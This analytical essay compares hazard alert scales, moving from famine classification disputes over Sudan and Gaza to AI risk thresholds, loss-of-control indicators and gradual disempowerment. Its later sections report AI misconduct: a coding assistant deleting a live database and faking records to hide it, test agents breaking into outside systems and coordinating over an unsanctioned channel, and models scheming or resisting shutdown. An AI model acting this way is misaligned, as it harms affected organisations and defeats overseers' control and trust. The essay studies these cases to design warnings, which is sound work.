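The level in Sudan has since come down, and by May 2026 no area was classified in famine, though fourteen were still at risk. IPC (2026) attributes the improvement in two towns, El Fasher and Kadugli, largely to starving people moving to places with somewhat better supplies. In October, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported surveys of two camps in South Darfur that found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished, both above the famine threshold. The IPC issued an alert rather than a famine classification, because malnutrition alone isn't enough for one.

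The most detailed dispute concerns Gaza. IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), published on 22 August, found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The committee thought conditions in neighbouring North Gaza were similar or worse, but left that area unclassified because it had too little evidence. Israel denied that there was a famine, demanded a retraction, and said it would ask donors to stop funding the IPC (Jewish News, *Israel demands retraction of ‘fraudulent’ Gaza famine report*). On 11 September, Israel published a long rebuttal, *Politics Disguised as Science* (COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

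The IPC has two malnutrition thresholds, 30% for children's weight for their height and 15% for the circumference of their upper arms, which is quicker to measure. Israel's best-known charge was wrong in claiming that the IPC had halved the threshold from 30% to 15% for this report only. The committee had used arm measurements in all its Gaza reviews since October 2023, and none of the earlier ones found famine.

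Israel had a better argument about how to convert one measure into the other. The committee relied on surveys from the Middle East in which weight-for-height gave rates 1.9 times as high as arm measurements, which makes the 30% weight-for-height threshold equivalent to about 16% by arm measurement. Israel put the ratio at 1.3, which gives a threshold of about 23%. The difference matters less if the committee was right that malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was doubling every four weeks, because a rise from 15% to 23% would then take about two and a half weeks.

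The trend was therefore crucial, and the committee had left itself open to criticism over it. According to Israel's rebuttal, the figures in the report's annex showed no rise during July, and the full July data published on 8 August gave a rate of 12.2%. The committee explained on 30 August that it had used a larger dataset, received on 12 August, which wasn't in the report. Israel called that dataset close to fraudulent. The omission doesn't prove fraud, but it meant that outside experts couldn't have reproduced the report's most important graph on the day of the finding.

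Both sides agreed that the samples weren't representative, since many of the children were in feeding programmes. Israel argued that the samples exaggerated malnutrition, while the committee thought they understated it because those children had been getting extra food. A proper household survey could have settled the matter, but the fighting and restrictions on access prevented one.

The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the case for famine. By 15 August Gaza's health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition across all of Gaza. Israel calculated that a famine in Gaza City alone should be killing 100 to 200 people a day. The committee had already argued that the ministry missed people who died at home and people whose injuries would have healed with proper food, and it inferred that deaths had passed the threshold. Some undercounting is certain in a collapsed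 health system, but this was a large gap to fill by expert judgement. The label "reasonable evidence" described the finding accurately, but most headlines said only "famine".

In December 2025, two months into a ceasefire, the IPC reported that there was no longer a famine. The Israeli government said that "even the IPC had to admit" this, and in the same statement called the new report deliberately distorted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

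### What the safeguards cost

Officials can cite published criteria when a colleague or a foreign government pressures them. But the criteria also stop a body from acting on what it strongly suspects, as in North Gaza, and they give a government a reason to block surveys if it fears what they would find. IPC maps already mark areas with inadequate evidence, and the IPC could treat that marking as a warning wherever neighbouring areas are in phase 4 or 5. The warning would sometimes be wrong, but a government could correct it by letting surveyors in.

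If the experts are named, people can check them for conflicts of interest, which nobody could do while WHO kept its flu committee secret. But naming them also exposes them to pressure. Israel accused members of the famine committee of publicly supporting attacks by Hamas and the Houthis, and some specialists may decline to serve if they expect that kind of scrutiny. Secrecy is still worse for a public scale, because people can't investigate accusations against anonymous experts.

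Separating the assessment from the response reduces the assessors' authority, because they can't make anyone act on the level they set. The famine committee partly gave up this separation in Gaza when it called on governments, in the same report as its finding, to "exert maximum pressure to achieve a ceasefire". It is understandable that specialists who believe children are starving would have a view. But UN agencies could have made that appeal on the same day, and critics would have had one less reason to call the committee political.

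The main drawback of outside review is delay. When a danger moves quickly, one official can raise the level first and have a committee review the decision afterwards, as WHO's Director-General did with Ebola in May 2026. A single decision-maker can also act when the experts are split, as the Director-General did over mpox. The famine committee instead reviews before publication, which gives its findings more weight but delays them when people are already dying.

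A duty to explain decisions is the least burdensome of these safeguards. Ireland's ministers gave their reasons within hours, but this led to a public quarrel that the health minister then had to play down, according to Today FM (2020). Intelligence agencies can explain less, though they can at least say what kind of evidence has changed.

For most dangers, specialists should set the level that describes the danger, and politicians should decide on the response and explain publicly when they reject advice. This works only if the government wants to know how bad things are. In Tigray, an outside body was needed to gather its own evidence, but even the IPC couldn't do that during the siege.

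## What alert scales for AI already exist?

AI companies write most AI alert levels, decide when a model has reached one, and can change the levels afterwards. Their scales grade a model by what it could do, while others grade a single incident or the state of the world. These scales can give different ratings, because a model that poses little risk of catastrophe can still break into another organisation's computers during a test, as several did in 2026.

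### Thresholds for a model

A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger protection once a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans whatever its rivals do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
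| New weapons: a model can replace the few experts able to develop new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage: people rely on a model so heavily that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that it won't |
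| Automated research: AI could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, research better security, and test models for bad behaviour | Strong arguments that neither outsiders, staff nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

These four alarms are separate and don't form a single scale. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third, but says it can't commit to following the right-hand column unilaterally.

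The doubling test is the most precise part of the policy. Suppose in a normal year a developer triples its computing power and triples how efficiently it uses that power, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The test also requires Anthropic to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and to expect the trend to bring even greater acceleration.

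The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A "high" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "critical" one needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and matches them to levels of security against theft. Since September 2025 it has also covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

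It isn't always clear who declares an alert level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers. The experts couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Four of the nine companies had no published framework.

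### Moving the goalposts

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a strong trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It has rewritten the policy several times since:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to operate and copy itself autonomously now prompts more tests, not automatic protections | At the level first considered, the ability didn't justify those protections |
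| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance | Abilities don't come grouped in discrete levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | The main danger was many people getting round the filters, not a few employees stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Made promises to delay depend on competitors | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
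| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress no longer meets the research threshold, even if AI is all that sustains it | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic announced that it was putting that standard into effect.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call this kind of retreat "moving goalpost". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns on AI risk and marks companies partly on whether they endorsed a statement against superintelligence that it organised. But Anthropic's own policy confirms that the company retreated from its promise.

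The criticism is less fair to some of the smaller changes. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024, and in 2026 it introduced regular risk reports with a process for outside experts to review the unredacted text. Some redefinitions corrected ambiguities. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or evading it when the same company writes the threshold, applies it and faces the consequences of crossing it.

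Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, because the public is exposed to the risk from all developers together, and one company's pause might achieve little if its rivals caught up within months. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors, and the reviewers saw the same condition across the industry. But if every company's conditions for pausing depend on the others, none may ever be met. By mid-2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all endorsed the option of a joint pause, but their proposals didn't define what would start it, what would end it or who would decide.

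### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

The number in the automated research threshold soon proved hard to apply. In February 2026, two weeks before the big rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said its latest model hadn't crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. In August the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2.

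METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the private version of that estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. With a ninefold baseline, that is a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure in AI progress. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

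ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as last year. This measure is similar to the policy's threshold but uses a different baseline. The policy compares progress with what would have happened without much help from AI, and last year's progress already included some of that help.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. Using forecasts makes sense here because benchmark results come after the research that produced them, much as deaths from hunger come after the food has run out. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.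 But it had also stopped METR from publishing some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors, so the public can't check the basis for the change.

Then on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The plan attached to the threshold doesn't include such a pause, and the policy requires a delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when its rivals can all make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws that limit its speed.

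This sequence complicates both sides of the argument about goalposts. The company took a burdensome step that its weakened policy probably didn't require. But it may have been more willing to declare the threshold crossed because doing so no longer forced a pause. WHO made a similar trade-off when it separated its influenza phases from national action.

### Grading by expected harm

A capability threshold does not specify how much harm will follow. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened at Oxford, proposes grading AI systems by expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood with its severity. Each tier would have responses set in advance. In the memo's example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance.

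These examples fit a single cut-off on expected harm only within limits. If the minor harm has size *m* and the serious one size *s*, both rejected risks must be larger than both accepted ones. That requires

0.05*s* > 0.85*m* and 0.95*m* > 0.01*s*,

so the serious harm must be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. A catastrophe that killed millions would be far worse than that, and under the same cut-off even a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable.

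Tiers like these would supply the probability that the cost-loss rule needs, if anyone could estimate it. Cyberattacks are a good candidate for such estimates, because organisations already report them and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For loss of control, Caputo and colleagues think even the severity is hard to estimate. They suggest basing the tiers on scenarios instead, with the full scenario at the top and partial versions of it lower down. If that fails too, they suggest using capability thresholds. So for loss of control, the danger that worries people most, the proposal may end up close to what companies already do.

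Two of the memo's other ideas would help under any system. One is a safety buffer that moves borderline cases into the higher tier and grows with the uncertainty and the stakes. Even a 5% buffer would have put Anthropic's 1.97 over the threshold, at least on the numerical part of the test. The other is to grade a model repeatedly, from before training until after release, because attackers may find new uses for a model that hasn't changed. The memo also argues that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, while companies supply technical knowledge.

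### A colour scale for loss of control

The United States rates single cyber incidents of all kinds from 0 to 5 on its Cyber Incident Severity Schema. A bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" for AI but doesn't set levels of severity. The definition includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it could cover anything from a chatbot failing to follow an instruction to a disaster.

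In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale for the state of the world. Unlike the AI Safety Clock, it has written rules. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of an attack. They list seven indicators:

- Scheming: secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate.
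- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round controls.
- Deception: creating false beliefs by misstating or strategically omitting important facts.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: gaining access, permissions or data beyond what operators allow.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal. One game-playing system trained with a coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.
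- Drift: gradually losing good behaviour after release.

The level depends mainly on where these signs appear and how often. "Production" means ordinary use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Colour and name | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No signs in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Green, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents |
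| 3 | Orange, high | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together; signs growing more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm. And/or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system successfully pursuing its own goals, with effects spreading through critical infrastructure |

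Tkeshelashvili and colleagues name three models for their new scale. Britain's terrorism threat levels measure the likelihood of an attack, the US military's DEFCON scale measures the readiness of forces, and the WHO pandemic phases measure the spread of a disease. The new scale mostly follows signs as they spread from the laboratory into ordinary use, so it is closest to the WHO phases, which WHO had dropped more than a decade earlier. The new scale's colours and names match those of the cyber schema, which grades single events.

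The scale has no rule for lowering the level. That would be fine for grading a single event, but a rating of the state of the world needs to be able to improve. The institute found all seven indicators in research or in use, so levels 0 and 1 are already impossible. The scale also counts incidents without adjusting for how much people use AI. If agents caused 5 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 50 in a billion the next, the level might rise even though the rate had fallen by 90%. The level also rises when a company reports its incidents honestly, but not when it keeps them secret.

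The institute takes no position on the current level, and one of its examples shows why choosing one would be difficult. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database and then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. The case also involved concealment and real harm, so it meets three of the first four conditions for level 4. Yet they call it isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. It is unclear from the table whether a case must meet all of a level's conditions or only one.

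Ritika Verma offers a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), where she says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. This is a better test than counting the indicators present, but it isn't among the conditions for level 4.

### Where would the 2026 break-ins go?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

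Anthropic's assessment, published in September, covers four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

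All five cases involved unauthorised resource acquisition. The OpenAI agents' message board also fits the institute's definition of manipulation, which includes coordinating with other AI systems to gain access. The level then depends on two words that the institute doesn't define:

| | Concealment means actively hiding something | Concealment includes using an unsanctioned channel |
|---|---|---|
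| Tests never count as production | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Tests that reach real systems count as production | Level 3 | Level 4 |

If tests never count as production, these are research findings, which still reach level 2 because findings at two companies point to the same indicator. The argument for this reading is that nobody had released the agents to do this work for customers. But the second row seems right for a scale meant to describe danger to the public, because the affected organisations weren't taking part in a test, and an evaluation accidentally connected to the internet is hardly "controlled".

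It is harder to decide what counts as concealment. An agent that falsifies records is plainly hiding something, but one that uses a forbidden message board may only be taking the quickest route to its goal, even if its operators don't notice. If concealment includes the second kind of behavior, the OpenAI case would gain a third indicator, scheming, and could reach level 4, assuming that incidents at two companies are "widespread" and the break-in did measurable harm. If any single condition is enough for level 4, the harm alone would put both bottom-row cells at that level.

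Level 3 is the most defensible answer. An unsanctioned channel is weak evidence of strategic concealment, and Anthropic found no such concealment in its own cases. Under Verma's test, the situation is level 3 as long as the companies can still stop their agents. But a careful reader could grade the same facts yellow, orange or red. The institute could narrow that range by publishing its own grades for these five cases, with reasons, before a worse case needs grading.

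## Could alert levels signal a gradual loss of human influence to AI?

Gradual disempowerment may never produce an event as easy to grade as the 2026 break-ins, which had dates and involved agents that investigators could count. Even if no AI system disobeyed anyone, a bank, a ministry or a film studio could hand AI one task after another, each time for a good reason, until the people formally in charge could no longer change the outcome.

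### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reasons large institutions serve people. One is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. Another is that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to keep them running. An employer has to pay enough to attract workers, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the work instead, people lose this source of influence over institutions, and their votes and purchases may have less effect too.

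In the economy, people would lose wages and then their part in business decisions, because companies that waited for human approval would fall behind faster rivals. The state would depend less on its citizens for revenue and administration, and so have less reason to listen to them. In culture, AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and help shape what they want. Each change would make the others more likely. For instance, companies that grew rich by automating could lobby against rules that kept people involved. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs.

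*Gradual disempowerment*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen in a company. The first firms to adopt AI advisers do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors can still legally overrule the AI, but doing so has become too expensive.

Critics accept parts of this argument but doubt that people as a whole would lose influence. Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects a few people to gain most of the power, rather than everyone to lose it. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about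 to lose power, and would have strong reasons to prevent it. Davidson guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, a loss of influence by everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

This is a good argument about the people at the top, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no capital. People can also keep ownership of something after losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them.

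Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios all push the same way, whereas people resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Resistance might fail, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But he is probably right that human influence wouldn't decline smoothly, so an alert scale for this danger would have to be able to fall as well as rise.

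The usefulness of alert levels also depends on how quickly humans lose influence. A reader's comment on Kulveit's essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* gives faster AI progress and more concentrated power as reasons to doubt the gradual disempowerment scenario. If that is right, a scale that changes once a year would be useless. Davidson thinks a gradual problem is less urgent because people can respond as it emerges. But they can respond only if they notice it, which makes a warning more valuable. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, adds that some threats weaken the ability to respond to them, as HIV does by attacking the immune system. In such cases, the point of no return comes well before the end, and usually nobody can pinpoint it.

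### Rules written for incidents

Gradual disempowerment is a standing condition, since it would build up across a whole population with no single incident to report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how rules written for incidents work when applied to such conditions. They devised eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents.

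The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. They immediately escalate a few kinds of events, such as a developer losing control of a model, before anyone is hurt. For the rest, the assessor decides whether to group the incident with related ones, grades the harm on a five-point scale, and checks whether the harm crosses borders or does permanent damage with effects abroad. The last criterion covers near misses.

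| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with AI; mass-produced sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting, which was out of scope; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

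The criteria worked well for single, severe events with a traceable cause, but less well for harm to chatbot users. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation was serious enough to escalate, so the assessors had to group them. Even as a group, they scored only 3 in each category on the numerical descriptions, and escalation on severity required a 4. The "escalate" result therefore seems to rest on the assessors' judgement of the total harm.

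Raising the alert level once for such a harm doesn't solve the problem either. The harm is always present in every country, so it always meets the criteria for spread. If that is enough to trigger an alarm, the alarm stays on indefinitely, much like the polio emergency that WHO kept in force for more than a decade. Otherwise, the harm never triggers an alarm at all.

Existing laws tend to set triggers that a gradual loss of influence would never meet. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The EU's AI Act mostly requires harm to have happened already. If a million people each lost a little say over their lives, that would trigger neither law.

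The study's sample of ten incidents is small, and the same team wrote the criteria and applied them. None of the incidents involved an institution that could no longer overrule its AI. The study supports a conclusion about how to design alarms, but it doesn't show how far disempowerment has gone.

Gomez and colleagues take their alternative from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they track losses against a baseline and escalate only when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. People would first have to agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and then set the tolerances. At present, OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can combine the two companies' figures.

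Whether an alert is triggered can also depend on whether it tracks a rate or a count. If the number of ChatGPT users grew by half and the share at risk stayed at 0.07%, the number of people at risk would rise from 500,000 to 750,000. That increase might trigger an alert based on the count, but not one based on the rate. Hospitals need the count, but judging whether the product has become more dangerous requires the rate.

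Setting a tolerance also involves a value judgement. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, call for "acceptable baselines", but the easiest baseline is the rate when monitoring begins. Using it would implicitly treat today's harm as acceptable. If nobody else sets the baselines, AI companies will in effect set their own.

### What can anyone measure now?

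A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers metrics and news on AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, and gives gradual disempowerment as its reason for doing so. Collecting these figures in one place is useful, but to turn a dashboard into an alert scale, somebody has to decide which values are cause for concern. It is also much easier to count what AI does than what people could still stop it doing, a problem that affects every measure in this area.

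*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of individual users, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for the risk that Claude would distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Out of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

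These figures mostly measure potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The second figure is probably too low because it relies largely on people coming back to express regret.

Sharma and colleagues also found that these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a rise in prevalence, but it could reflect a change in who was leaving ratings, or people becoming more willing to discuss their problems. An alarm for abnormal change would have gone off without anyone knowing whether Claude's effect on people had changed.

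Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction could mistake a loss of independence for an improvement.

Claude models did the classifying. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases, which are very rare in ordinary use. The test set may have contained many more severe cases, but exact agreement would still be a better measure.

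A bigger gap is that the study covers single conversations, not institutions. Sharma and colleagues would not count someone as disempowered merely for forgetting how to navigate by the stars now that they have GPS. That is sensible for one person, but if every ship's officer forgot, the shipping industry could not manage without GPS, and no study of individual voyages would reveal this dependence.

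For paid work, the most direct measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that it has 240 projects in 23 fields, worth over $140,000 in total, or roughly $600 each. The score is the share of projects in which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026).

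That is very fast progress, but the score measures how well AI can do work for clients, not how much power they have lost to it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the projects on such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that whole professions could be automated. The score could also reach 100% without clients losing any power, as long as they could still reject a bad design and hire someone else. Equally, an office could become unable to function without an AI system that would score badly.

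The missing indicator is people's power to overrule AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines the power of a person who takes advice from an AI as what they can still guarantee whatever the AI tells them. In the paper's model, following the AI's advice gives its later advice more weight, so this power can shrink even though the person remains free to ignore every message. An institution could test this directly by switching off its AI for a week and measuring how much work its staff completed, or by giving staff some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they caught.

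### A benefits agency over five years

Suppose an agency decides who receives disability benefits. Each year, an AI system makes more of the decisions without human review, and a smaller share of appeals succeed. The figures in this example are invented.

| Year | Decisions without human review | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 7% |
| 4 | 70% | 4% |
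| 5 | 90% | 2% |

The agency's director would present the last column as good news, and might be right. If the appeal panel never overturns a correct decision, then

share of appeals that succeed = share of appealed decisions that are wrong × share of those that the panel corrects.

Two very different agencies could both reach 2%:

| | Appealed decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions corrected | Appeals that succeed |
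|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Year 5, better decisions | 3.3% | 60% | 2% |
| Year 5, weaker oversight | 20% | 10% | 2% |

In the second row, the AI makes far fewer mistakes than people did. In the third, it makes as many as they did, but the panel has learned to trust it. Experienced caseworkers could tell these two situations apart by deciding a random sample of appealed cases from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer. A sample of 400 would measure an error rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish it from 3.3%.

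The first indicator can mislead too. A clerk who approves 300 AI decisions an hour spends 12 seconds on each, but the agency could still record every one as reviewed.

An alarm on abnormal change would do fairly well here. If the tolerance were a fall of a quarter in the appeal success rate within a year, the drop from 10% to 7% would set it off in year 3. It is unusual to sound an alarm when a figure seems to be improving, but it would be right here because somebody needs to find out why the rate fell. However, if the rate fell by only a tenth each year, the alarm would never sound, and the rate would still reach 2% after 17 years. Gomez and colleagues also allow for alarms at fixed thresholds, which this danger needs because a gradual enough loss never looks abnormal. The agency might, for example, have to show every year that the panel corrects at least half of the wrong decisions in the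 sample.

Applied to the same five years, the older designs would give different results. Their thresholds here are also invented, so the reasons for each change matter more than the exact years.

| Year | Phases | Colours | Clock | Ember | Percentiles with judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yellow | 10 minutes | White | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yellow | 9 minutes | Yellow | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yellow | 7 minutes | Yellow to red | 2 |
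| 4 | 4 | Yellow | 5 minutes | Red | 3 |
| 5 | 5 (top) | Orange for a month | 4 minutes | Purple | 4 (top) |

The phases change when the share of decisions that go unreviewed passes 20, 40, 60 and 80%. Anyone can check which phase applies, and a law could ban further automation at phase 4. But the ban would apply whether the AI was making better or worse decisions than people. Governments made a similar mistake before 2009 when they tied vaccine orders to a phase that ignored severity.

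Under a colour-coded system like the American terror alerts, a minister sets the level without published thresholds. The minister approved the automation, has probably saved money by it, and can cite the fall in appeals as evidence that it works well. The level probably stays at yellow until newspapers find a group of people whom the system wrongly refused. The minister then raises it to orange, and the agency pays staff overtime to review cases manually until press coverage fades.

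A panel of experts moves the clock every January, so its warning can come up to a year late. Each move would bring headlines and perhaps a parliamentary hearing, but it wouldn't require anyone to act. Nobody could tell from "5 minutes" whether the panel was worried about the automation or the appeals, or what the agency should do to get the clock moved back a minute.

For the ember, experts would judge in advance how the risk of uncorrected mistakes grows with automation. They might put the change to moderate risk between 15 and 25% automation, to high risk between 40 and 60%, and to very high risk between 75 and 85%. The agency could then see in year 1 that its plan for year 4 was in the red part of the bar, before it signed the contract or let its caseworkers go. A second bar could show how much further automation could go before the risk became high if there were regular blind checks.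 The ember gives the earliest warning of the five, but the experts would have little past experience to base it on. It would also show a lower risk if automation fell back from 90 to 45%, even if nobody remained who knew how to do the work.

A drought-style scale would compare the agency with, say, 200 similar ones. In year 3 its 45% is higher than at 96% of them in year 1, which points to level 3, while the appeals figures point to level 0. The scale's author calls some caseworkers, hears that they can no longer explain the system's refusals, and settles on level 2. Only this design, of the five, makes it someone's job to investigate the conflict between the two figures. If level 2 also released money for extra reviewers, as D2 releases payments to ranchers, help would arrive in year 3, but the agency would have a reason to exaggerate its problems. The level also depends on the baseline.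 If the author compared each year with that year's average and every agency automated equally fast, 90% would be normal by year 5 and the level would be 0.

### Would such a scale mean anything?

A scale of alert levels can be useful without an agreed endpoint, unlike a clock that counts down to midnight. The Drought Monitor, for example, grades dryness without defining a final drought. People disagree about which kinds of influence matter and whose, and some would be happy to live in a prosperous society run by benevolent AI, a possibility that 80,000 Hours takes seriously. A scale could still grade whether people can reverse a particular arrangement, such as the agency's, without first settling how much AI a good society should have. Since the point of no return is usually impossible to locate, it would be wise to put the upper levels well short of total dependence.

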